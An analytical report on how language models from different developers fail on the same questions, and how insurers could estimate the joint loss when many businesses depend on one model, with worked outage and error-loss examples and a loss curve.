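Ding also found that when the same options appeared in a different order, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer on only 56% of 48 questions, and a smaller version of the model on 35%. Two deployers who give a model the same facts in a different order might therefore make different mistakes. In the estimation tests, by contrast, the instructions affected errors much less than the question did. Some models were run with two versions of the prompt, and differences between runs accounted for at most 11% of the variation in their errors. Multiple-choice questions may be more sensitive to layout, because a model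 that is unsure can default to a particular letter.

Deployers also differ in how much they leave to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines developers who used AI in contests on Kaggle, a data-science website. The choices developers made themselves stayed diverse, while those they left to the model converged on common defaults. If businesses behave similarly, they will be most exposed to a shared fault in the details they leave unspecified. However, the study measured how similar the code was, and similar code is not necessarily faulty.

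None of these studies compares businesses that fine-tuned one model on their own data for the same job, which is the comparison that matters most for adapted versions. The evidence suggests that much of the overlap in failures remains when prompts differ, but it can't be used to set a correlation in an insurer's formula.

### Rival systems with the same blind spots

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared three commercial systems for each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, reading emotions from faces, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The vendors included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Because the systems came from different vendors, and Toups and colleagues could not find out whether any of them shared components, the study is not direct evidence about deployers of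 one model, though it is sometimes read that way.

On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, they misidentified 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. With independent errors, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

Improvements to a single system seldom helped the people whom all three had failed. When a system improved, 27% of the errors it could have fixed were on cases that both rivals also got wrong, but only 10% of the errors it did fix were on such cases. When Amazon improved its text system between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 cases in one dataset that all three systems had got wrong. It also made new errors on 78 others that both rivals already got wrong, so the number of people whom all three failed did not change.

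Language models show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a test on job applications. They measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, when both err | If wrong answers were chosen at random |
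|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they had the same developer or the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those shared features. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair, while having the same developer added only 2 points. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Buying from both companies as a safeguard would therefore have given a customer almost no extra protection.

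The random-choice figures in the table make the overlap look somewhat larger than it is, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models can also favour a letter regardless of the answer it stands for. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after removing the effect of overall skill, though it came mainly from one very small model. Ding allowed for such preferences in a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. When both models in each pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15, 10 of 14 and 6 of 12 cases. Letter preferences alone would have produced agreement in 27% to 38% of cases. The excess for the last pair could be due to chance.

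AI systems also share errors on tasks that aren't multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated models could affect job applicants. Each firm ranks the same applicants with a language model and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms choose at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the 20 firms used different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all 20 used one model that always produced the same ranking, the figure would be 75%. Using different models therefore prevents most of the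 exclusion that a single model would cause, but still excludes far more applicants than independent decisions would.

Some applicants may be unsuitable for the job, and 20 careful recruiters would also agree about many of them, so the 20% is not an error rate. In a second simulation, every firm had one vacancy to fill, so the number of people hired was the same however the firms ranked applicants. When the firms shared a model instead of using different ones, the people hired got jobs they had ranked higher, because the same favourites received many offers and could choose among them. But the applicants whom people judged best qualified were less likely to be hired.

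### When every model is wrong

Pairs of models can often give the same wrong answer even when the whole group rarely fails together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet all 15 models failed together on only 1.6% of the questions.

The co-failure rate is the share of test questions that every model in a group gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, a rate of 5.2%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because there were so few joint failures.

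Pairwise correlations don't determine this rate, just as they didn't determine the worst year's loss for the 10,000 deployers. A small example based on Chen's proof shows why. Three models, A, B and C, each answer four questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model gets two of the four questions wrong, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the three models never all fail on the same question in the first case, while in the second they all fail on one of the four. Pairwise correlations don't show this difference because it depends on whether the third model is also wrong when the other two are.

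Chen then used the pairwise results to calculate the co-failure rate that the usual models of dependence would predict. A single-factor Gaussian copula predicted 2.1%, a Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for every pair of models predicted 2.3%, and a Clayton copula, which has tail dependence, predicted 2.6%. These rates correspond to seven to nine of the 330 questions, while Chen observed co-failures on 17. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the single-factor prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4.

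An earlier version of the analysis had put the observed co-failure rate at 32 times the predicted rate. Chen had used the correlation between the right-or-wrong results (0.53) in Vasicek's formula instead of the correlation between the underlying scores (0.78), which is a possible mistake with this formula. The lower correlation gave a predicted rate of 0.16%. Most of the apparent gap came from this calibration mistake, which is a good reason to check which correlation any similar claim uses.

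Chen attributes the remaining gap to a common shock, a set of questions that every model gets wrong. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of questions are of this kind and that each model independently fails on 20% of the others. Two models then fail together on 8.8% of questions, and 67 models on 5%, because adding models doesn't help with questions that none can answer. A Gaussian copula fitted to the same pairs also gives 8.8% for two models, but less than one in 100,000 for 67. In Chen's data, the observed rate likewise matched the prediction for two models but rose to 2.5 times the prediction as the group grew to 67.

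The gap for the separate-correlation version is a little less certain than it looks, because Chen had to adjust the estimated correlations between pairs. They were not consistent with one another, so no Gaussian copula could reproduce them all. The adjustment lowered their average from 0.78 to 0.74 and probably made the prediction too low.

Chen repeated the test on harder mathematics, programming and science.

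| Test | Models | Every model wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to about 3% |
| Science, written answers | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

In the programming test, the observed rate was 3.1 times the single-factor prediction, but with only five joint failures the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.2. On the harder mathematics the ratio was 8.3. Chen warns against reading this as worse co-failure, because the observed rate was slightly lower than on the first set. The fitted correlation was also lower, which reduced the prediction.

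The two science tests used the same pool of questions, and the main difference was whether the models saw four options. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about one in three million. Without options, a model that doesn't know the answer has almost no chance of guessing it. The comparison is imperfect because a group of 18 models is more likely to fail together than a group of 52. The rate for written answers also depends on the marking. A panel of five AI judges marked them by majority vote. The rate falls to 3.8% if one judge is enough to count an answer as correct, and rises to 24.1% if all five must accept it.

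Even so, the written-answer tests seem more relevant to deployers. A customer-service agent writes a reply or makes a booking, usually without being given four options that include the right one. Multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore understate how often all available models would fail on the same real case.

### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose two models share no flaws, and each fails on 5% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones. If half the questions are hard, each model is wrong 25% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6.25% of all questions, but they are both wrong on 10.25%, a correlation of 0.21. Toups and colleagues tried a similar explanation on the commercial systems. It would reproduce the results only if roughly a quarter of the cases were about 3.5 times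 as hard as average, which they considered extreme.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They took a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model j gets question i right is

N(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here N is the cumulative bell curve, θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Agreement between two models beyond what this formula predicts would be evidence of a shared flaw. Once the formula accounted for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

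That doesn't prove that the models are independent. The formula estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, there appeared to be almost no excess correlation among them. As they added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the leaderboard data can't show which explanation is right.

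When deployers fail on the same case, the size of the loss doesn't depend on whether the cause was a flaw in the model's training data or the difficulty of the question. If every deployer gives the same wrong advice about a new tax rule, their customers are no better off because the rule was hard. The cause does affect whether the alternatives would have done better. A different model might avoid a flaw in training data, but other models, and perhaps human staff, would probably also have failed on a question that is hard for everybody.

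In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict which pairs of models fail together. They had 38 models each answer 100 open-ended prompts several times, then compressed the answers, as one would shrink a computer file. Two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than separately, so the saving measures how similar they are. To remove similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often, they compared the saving with the saving for randomly scrambled versions of the texts.

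Pairs of models whose texts were less similar by this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' accuracy, similarity of meaning, and how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. After these controls, the rank correlation between difference in the texts and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) and was negative on every benchmark. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 48% lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar. With accuracy held fixed, similarity of meaning alone had no clear relationship to shared wrong answers.

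The method needs only a model's output, so a deployer or an insurer could apply it to models whose inner workings are secret. But a correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation left after those adjustments, so a buyer could learn little from it about any particular pair. The study is also observational, so it doesn't show that choosing less similar models would prevent joint failures. And because it covers only pairs of models, it can't predict the co-failure rate of a larger group.

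### From test questions to losses

Every system in these tests answers the same questions, but deployers as different as a hair salon and an insurer rarely put the same case to a model. Suppose that when two deployers each handle a case, there is a 1% chance that the cases are effectively the same, and that their errors are otherwise unrelated. If the correlation on identical cases is 0.91, as in the estimation tests, the correlation between the two deployers' errors is only about 0.009. That still reduces 10,000 deployers to an effective number of about 110. The 1% is a guess, and no benchmark contains the data to replace it, which would have to come from records of what deployers actually ask.

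Benchmarks also give every question the same weight. If a wrong answer to one of the 330 mathematics problems would cost $1 million and a wrong answer to any other $100, the joint loss would depend almost entirely on whether all the models fail on that one problem. The chance that they all do is 5.2% if stakes and difficulty are unrelated. It would be higher if expensive cases tend to be unusual, and lower if deployers give those cases to their staff instead.

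Human checks will stop some shared errors, though perhaps fewer than a reviewer's general accuracy suggests. Toups and colleagues compared two AI systems and two dermatologists on 656 pictures of skin lesions. The AI systems failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent on pictures that both doctors judged correctly, but more often than that on pictures that both doctors got wrong. A doctor reviewing the AI's work would therefore tend to be weakest where the systems fail together. The doctors' errors overlapped even more than the systems' did, so replacing people with AI doesn't necessarily make failures more correlated. The systems' joint failures also varied with skin tone. They were 8.2% above what independent errors would produce for the darkest skin and 1.5% below it for the lightest, while the doctors showed no such difference.

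Faulty test questions are a particular problem for co-failure rates. If the answer key is wrong, all the models that answer correctly are marked wrong together, which looks exactly like a common shock. Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible errors in the key for 5.5% of their estimation questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average error by only about 5%, so they hardly affected the correlations. Co-failure rates are far more sensitive to such errors. If eight or nine of Chen's 17 joint failures in mathematics came from bad keys, or from a grading program that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, most of the gap between the observed and predicted rates would disappear. There is no evidence that so many did, but Chen had to re-mark all the answers after an earlier grading program undercounted one model's correct answers by 26 percentage points. The programming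 test is less exposed to these errors because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution.

As models improve, correlations can rise while joint errors become rarer. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and both wrong on 10%, a correlation of about 0.38, and their successors are each wrong on 2% and both wrong on 1.5%. The correlation has doubled to about 0.74, but joint errors have fallen by 85%. The finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is therefore compatible with smaller losses, as long as deployers don't respond by giving the models more work or checking it less. Because correlations and error rates can both change as models improve, neither should be applied on its own from older models, such as GPT-4.1 or those on the leaderboards, to current ones.

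To estimate losses from shared errors, an insurer would need to know who was using the systems and for what, as well as how often the systems failed together. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), Connor Toups explains that the researchers did not know where companies had deployed the commercial systems or who the downstream users were. They could establish that the systems failed the same people, but could not determine the resulting losses.

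## How can the loss for a real population of deployers be estimated?

To estimate a joint loss, an analyst first has to find out who uses the systems and for what, which Toups and colleagues could not do. The rest of the procedure comes from catastrophe modelling for storms and cyberattacks:

1. Map which deployers use which model, and for what.
2. Define an event precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
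3. Set the share of deployers that the event hits, and the loss at each.
4. Give the event a yearly frequency.
5. Do the same for other events and add up the losses.
6. Draw a curve that gives, for each amount of loss, the chance of losing at least that much in a year.

### One event, worked through

Suppose there are 50,000 deployers, and one model goes out of service for three days. Of the deployers, 40% use that model, and 30% of those use it for critical work, meaning work whose interruption costs them money the same day. Half of the critical users can't switch to another model or to their own staff, and each of them loses $20,000 a day. The loss is

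50,000 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $20,000 × 3 = $180 million.

In this illustrative example, 3,000 deployers lose $60,000 each, for a total of $180 million. If the market share, outage and daily cost stayed the same, but 60% of the model's users did critical work with it and none of those could switch, the loss would be $720 million.

Errors in the inputs multiply. Suppose the head count is right but each of the other five inputs could be wrong by a factor of two. If all five errors are in the same direction, the loss could be as low as $6 million or as high as $5.8 billion. If the errors are independent, and each input has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, the 95% range for the loss is about $38 million to $850 million, a factor of 22.

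The share that can't switch must be the share of critical users, not of all users. A business that has built a model into its main process probably finds it harder to switch than one that uses it to tidy up emails. If a survey found that 20% of all users could not switch, applying that figure to the critical users would lower the estimate to $72 million.

Multiplying by three also assumes that each day of an outage costs the same. A firm may be able to catch up after one lost day but start losing customers on the third. If the three days cost each firm $5,000, $20,000 and $35,000, the three-day total doesn't change, but a one-day outage costs the 3,000 deployers $15 million instead of $60 million.

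The daily loss needs to be checked against the size of the firms. A business with sales of $3 million a year takes in about $8,200 a day, so an outage could hardly cost it $20,000 a day unless it owed its customers compensation. A loss of $20,000 a day is more plausible for a much larger firm, and the critical users may not include 3,000 firms that large.

### Who uses which model, and for what

The best-known exposure figure is that three developers supply more than 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues take it from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The figure helps estimate only the first share in the calculation. An equal split would give each developer about 27%, but each offers several models, and a fault in one version affects only the customers who use that version.

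A developer's share of spending can also differ widely from its share of customers. If one developer has 100 customers who each pay $1 million a year, and another has 1,000 who each pay $50,000, the first has two thirds of their combined revenue but one eleventh of the customers.

Trout and colleagues themselves say that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents relies on the same three developers, the same two or three cloud companies, or the same tools and data sources. Nobody systematically maps which agents deal with which others, either. The 80% is better understood as a market estimate than as a count of businesses that would stop working.

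Developers' securities filings add a little information about the number of deployers. The more than 11,900 large customers in Anthropic's filing are a minimum count, because some of them are software companies with thousands of customers of their own. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue. This can reveal a large intermediary, but not the deployers it serves.

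An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but Laux and colleagues point out that it doesn't show how widely the company has deployed the model, which other systems the model can connect to, whether an outside firm set up the workflows, or whether the model complements staff or replaces them. The last of these affects the share of deployers that can't switch, because a firm that has kept its staff can go back to doing the work by hand. An insurer can ask about all this in a questionnaire, but Laux and colleagues expect even well-meant answers to be wrong or incomplete because AI use inside companies changes so quickly. They favour more frequent observation from inside the company, with its consent.

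Trout and colleagues also propose that insurers obtain usage data from the developers. The data would show who uses which version, but the number of requests is a poor guide to how much a deployer depends on the model. A shop that generates a million product descriptions a week sends far more requests than a clinic that sorts a few hundred urgent messages, but it may lose much less when the model stops working.

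A careful sample would probably improve the estimate more than a full list of customers. Suppose an insurer inspects 500 randomly chosen deployers out of the 50,000 and finds that 200 use the model, 60 of those use it for critical work, and 30 of those 60 can't switch. The 95% interval is then about 24% to 36% for the share of users doing critical work, and about 37% to 63% for the share of critical users that can't switch. Both intervals are much narrower than a factor of two either way. They hold only if the sample is random, though, and the deployers that agree to an inspection may be better run than the rest.

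### What counts as an event

The number of deployers an event affects depends on how the event is defined, and "the model fails" is too vague a definition. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2024) separates outages from compromises, in which somebody tampers with the model or the software around it, and allows for both happening at once. An outage affects everyone who needs the model that day, while a compromise affects whoever installed or used the altered version. In one of the broker's examples, attackers planted a malicious component in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, in December 2022. Users downloaded it at least 2,300 times, but that figure doesn't measure how many businesses lost money.

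Trout and colleagues want every AI catastrophe scenario to include an event definition, the channels through which losses spread, the probable maximum loss, and the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. For a shared model, the event definition should also include the model versions and access methods affected, how long the event lasts, and the time of day it starts. For example, the worst hours of OpenAI's outage in June 2025 fell within the British working day but ended before a Californian firm would have opened at nine.

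Outages are only one source of AI losses, which the insurer Allianz Commercial sorts into four categories, according to IT-Online. In a direct loss, the model's wrong output or action causes the harm. In an AI-related loss, AI is a material factor in a wider legal or business problem, such as a company overstating what its AI can do. In an AI-accelerated loss, criminals use AI to attack faster or more widely. In an AI-dependency loss, something other than AI causes the initial problem, and reliance on AI makes it last longer or cost more. OpenAI's June 2025 outage, which began with a routine server update, fits the last category.

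RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. It identifies five mechanisms through which AI could produce accumulation losses and finds that they operate across different lines of insurance. One event can therefore lead to claims under cyber, liability and other policies. An insurer that estimates each line separately may count the event twice, or may leave it out entirely because it seems too small to model in any single line.

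### What comparable events cost

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Parametrix, a company that models and insures cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. About a quarter of the companies were disrupted, and they lost an average of $44 million each. As in the example, multiplying the number of companies by the share disrupted and the average loss gives about the same total (500 × 0.25 × $44 million ≈ $5.5 billion).

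The losses were very uneven. Parametrix's averages ranged from $6 million per manufacturer to $143 million per airline, and health care and banking together bore 57% of the total. If one of the 3,000 deployers in the example lost as much as the average airline, the example's total would rise from $180 million to about $323 million. An estimate that uses one figure for every deployer therefore needs a separate list of the largest deployers.

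For cloud outages, the standard reference is *Cloud Down* (2018), from the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide. *Cloud Down* estimates that if a cyber incident took one of the top three cloud providers offline in the US for three to six days, businesses would lose $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the CrowdStrike loss. In both cases, an estimate based only on insurance claims would miss most of the loss.

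The method applies to AI better than the numbers do. A model outage should usually cause a smaller loss per deployer than a computer crash, because it stops only the tasks that need the model rather than everything the user does. A developer can also restore a rented model for everyone at once. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but staff then had to restart many of the machines by hand, and some companies needed days. Downloaded models are more like the CrowdStrike case, because each deployer has to repair its own copy.

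Wrong answers are the poorest fit. Companies knew at once that their computers had crashed, but they may use a faulty model for weeks. The calculation then needs the number of decisions before anyone notices, not the number of days without service. Suppose a fault adds wrong answers to 0.5% of decisions, a deployer makes 1,000 decisions a day, staff catch half of the errors, each remaining error costs $2,000, and the fault lasts 30 days, as Anthropic's routing error did before the first fix. Each deployer loses

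1,000 × 0.005 × 0.5 × $2,000 × 30 = $150,000.

All 6,000 critical users in the example would be exposed, including those with a backup, because they wouldn't switch away from a model that seems to work. The total loss is $900 million, five times the cost of the three-day outage.

Losses from natural catastrophes are also easier to model than losses from AI failures. A hurricane has a path and an end date, so an insurer can lay the path over a map of insured buildings. According to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says that AI failures have no such clear limits in place or time and can spread through whichever industries use the model. Estimating AI losses therefore requires a record of which deployers use which models instead of a geographical map.

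An insurer could also count cloud outages twice. According to Trout and colleagues, three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on. Cyber insurers have modelled failures of those companies for years. An insurer that adds a separate scenario for AI outages should check that its existing cloud scenario doesn't already include them.

### How often it happens

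Short outages happen often enough to be counted. Guy Carpenter noted several ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, and the developers' own records include later ones. Long outages are harder to estimate. Trout and colleagues observe that the large cloud companies have shown they can withstand shocks with little downtime, but that the model developers have not yet shown this.

An analyst can pool the records of several developers, but the combined record is still too short to estimate the chance of a long outage precisely. Suppose three developers have each run for four years without a three-day outage, which makes 12 developer-years. If the true chance were 1% a year for each developer, there would be no such outage in 12 developer-years 89% of the time. If it were 10%, there would still be none 28% of the time. Pooling also assumes that the developers are equally reliable and that one developer's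 outage doesn't overload the others. Extreme value theory can use a long list of short outages to estimate the chance of longer ones, but only if they have similar causes. A list of outages caused by server faults therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of one caused by a government order.

Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen warns against reading growth rates in public databases of AI incidents as estimates of insured loss. He found annual growth of between 29.7% and 62.2% in four databases of incidents and lawsuits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports his caution that these rates partly reflect wider use of AI, reporting habits and changes in what the databases cover. Allianz cites a count by the MIT AI Risk Initiative that rose from 179 incidents in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, or about 59% a year.

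Trout and colleagues tried to separate risk from use by building two indices for 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages press-reported incidents, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index averages user numbers, messages, tokens and business spending. Incidents rose to about 3.8 times their 2023 level and usage to about 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions they recalculated with one or two data series left out.

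The ratio may have fallen, but the size of the fall is doubtful. Journalists lose interest in routine failures, and Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the extra attention AI receives. Developers' figures have the opposite bias, because a company that looks harder finds more abuse. Only one comparison takes both of its figures from the same company. OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%.

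Even a perfect incident rate would not be enough to estimate joint losses, because it leaves out the number of victims. A fault that hits 10,000 businesses may enter a database as one incident, or as a dozen unrelated ones if nobody recorded which model was involved. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that would record the model and product version, the dates, the root cause and the estimated loss, which would let an analyst recognise a common shock. The existing records also cover the wrong kinds of event. RAND finds that misinformation dominates the incidents and intellectual property dominates the lawsuits, and neither is much like an outage or a month of wrong bookings.

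Insurers have received few AI-related claims so far. Allianz is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including shareholder suits and accidents that claimants blame on vehicle safety systems, and expects such cases to cost the insurance industry roughly $100 million. It considers this an undercount, because insurers may file a loss under cyber, product liability or crime without noting that AI was involved. The frequency of large shared events therefore has to come from expert judgement, preferably as a range.

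### From a list of events to a curve

Actuaries usually model the number of losses and the size of each loss separately. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* sets out the steps for AI subscriptions: draw a number of costly uses for each customer, draw a size for each use, stop at the customer's cap, and add up over all customers. That order works when customers are independent. For a shared fault, the simulation has to draw the fault first and then calculate the loss it causes each deployer. Drawing each deployer's losses separately would spread the losses from one fault over many different years and understate the total for the worst year.

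The table lists four events for the 50,000 deployers. The frequencies are invented, and each event happens at most once a year.

| Event | Chance in a year | Deployers that lose money | Loss at each | Total loss | Chance of at least that total in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day outage | 20% | 3,000 | $20,000 | $60 million | 22.8% |
| Three-day outage | 2% | 3,000 | $60,000 | $180 million | 3.5% |
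| Forced withdrawal, a week to replace the model | 1% | 3,000 | $140,000 | $420 million | 1.5% |
| Thirty days of undetected wrong answers | 0.5% | 6,000 | $150,000 | $900 million | 0.5% |

The last column is calculated from the second. A year's losses stay below $180 million only if none of the three largest events happens. If the events are independent, the chance of reaching $180 million is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995, or 3.5%. This method works because the smaller events in this list never add up to the next larger one. In a longer list they would, and the analyst would instead simulate many thousands of years and count how many reach each loss.

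Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the loss curve. The average loss is about $24 million a year, the 99% value at risk is $420 million, and the 99% expected shortfall is about $685 million. These results depend heavily on the yearly chance of the undetected fault, which is the least certain number in the table. If that chance were 1.5% instead of 0.5%, the value at risk would rise to $900 million, and an insurer could not determine from any existing record which figure is right. Drawing a curve for each plausible set of frequencies would be more honest than drawing one curve and quoting its value at risk.

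### Published loss figures

The published figures for AI losses are far larger than $900 million, but most of them measure something different. In the worst case that Trout and colleagues describe, a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage costs the US several trillion dollars in economic output over five years. Most of the loss comes from the reaction, as insurers withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI, regulators clamp down and investors pull out. Trout and colleagues give no probability for this case and do not tie the $100 billion to a particular failure.

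Trout and colleagues use September 11, 2001 as their precedent, but by their own figures the total cost of those attacks was only 2.7 times the direct damage to lives and property. Several trillion dollars on top of $100 billion implies a multiple of 20 or more. They note two reasons to expect a higher multiple for AI. AI investment has become a main driver of US growth, and the federal government limited the damage after 2001 by stepping in. Both are reasons for concern, but they don't show how large the multiple would be.

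A fault shared by ordinary businesses would also be unlikely to cause $100 billion in direct losses, because all 50,000 deployers in the example would have to lose $2 million each. A failure of critical infrastructure or an AI-assisted attack seems more likely to cause damage on that scale.

A second figure from the same work doesn't belong on a loss curve, because it measures growth lost when businesses hold back, which can happen without any model failing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, estimates that poor insurance could cost the US $200 billion in output over a decade. It started from an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will raise US output by up to 5.4% over ten years, lowered the fund's score for how ready the country is for AI, and reduced the gain in proportion.

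Hindustan Times reports that insurers specialising in AI put the potential legal liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. That range covers suits over chatbot harm and copyright as well as faults in deployers' products, so it can't be used as an estimate of the deployers' joint loss. None of these figures has a stated frequency, so none can be placed on the curve.

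### Measuring how concentrated the loss is

Loss concentration by event is the share of the total loss that each event contributes, and it depends on whether the total is the average yearly loss or the 99% expected shortfall. In the table of four events, the one-day outage accounts for about half of the average yearly loss and the undetected fault for less than a fifth, but years with the undetected fault account for two thirds of the expected shortfall. A deployer that wants to save money in ordinary years should therefore work on short outages, while an insurer or regulator that worries about the worst years should work on detecting wrong answers.

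How concentrated the loss is among those who bear it depends on who pays in the end. A common measure is the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each party's share of the loss. One divided by the index is the number of parties with equal losses that would give the same concentration. When the three-day outage costs 3,000 deployers $60,000 each, that number is 3,000.

Contracts change how concentrated the loss is. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, which covers a Gallagher Re report, puts the typical cap on a vendor's liability at 12 months of fees. Suppose each deployer pays the developer $12,000 a year and recovers the full cap, which is a generous assumption for an outage. The developer then bears $36 million of the $180 million. Suppose also that one insurer covers 1,000 of the deployers and pays each of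 them the remaining $48,000, for a total of $48 million. The other 2,000 deployers bear the last $96 million. The squared shares add up to about 0.11, so the loss is as concentrated as if nine parties had borne it equally, although 2,000 firms still bear more than half of it.

An insurer is exposed to both kinds of concentration. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports a remark by Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million to $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from an upstream failure. The total need not be larger in the second case, since 10,000 claims of $45,000 also make $450 million. But an insurer knows in advance the most it can owe one large client, while it can't know how many of its small clients rely on the same model unless somebody has recorded which models they use.

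### Checking the estimate from above

The methods so far estimate the loss from the bottom up, starting from deployers, uses and events. Bank supervisors compare bottom-up estimates with top-down ones, which predict the total loss from a few broad indicators. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this comparison to fleets of AI agents.

Their bottom-up measure covers one type of reversible harm at a time. It subtracts the harm that an agent's controls could prevent or undo from the harm the agent could do, weighting both by conditions. In their example, the possible harm is 1 and the controls can handle 1.5. In calm conditions, only 30% of the possible harm is active and the controls work fully, so the result is 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2, which means the agent is well contained. Under stress, the harm is multiplied by 2.2 and the controls work at 40%, so the result is 2.2 − 0.6 = +1.6. For a deployer, this is a reason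 to measure how well a backup works under stress, because a second provider that easily handles one firm's traffic may not cope when 20,000 firms switch to it within the same hour.

The top-down measure is a regression, a formula fitted to past data. It predicts a tail measure of the fleet's losses from indicators such as attack prevalence, model concentration, the number of steps agents take between human checks, and the time since anyone last validated the model.

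Theorem 2.13 in Nagaraj and Lee says when the two can agree. Let R be the bottom-up risk and x the indicators. The best prediction of R from x is its average value given x, and the variance of R splits into two parts:

variance of R = variance of that prediction + average variance of R that remains once x is known.

The second part is zero only if the indicators contain everything that matters for R, so a large remainder means that something else is driving the risk. In their simulation, three indicators explained 95% of the variance when nothing was hidden, and the rest was noise. When they added a hidden factor, the explained share fell to 53%. The drop measures how much the hidden factor matters, but they had chosen its strength themselves.

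An insurer could divide its deployers into industries or regions, calculate the bottom-up loss for each, and compare it with the loss a regression predicts from a few indicators. A group whose bottom-up loss is much higher than predicted deserves a closer look. The cause of the gap would still be unclear because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, a hidden shared factor, contagion between agents, and agents reacting to one another all produce the same pattern in aggregate data. The regression also needs data on past losses, and there is hardly any for severe shared faults.

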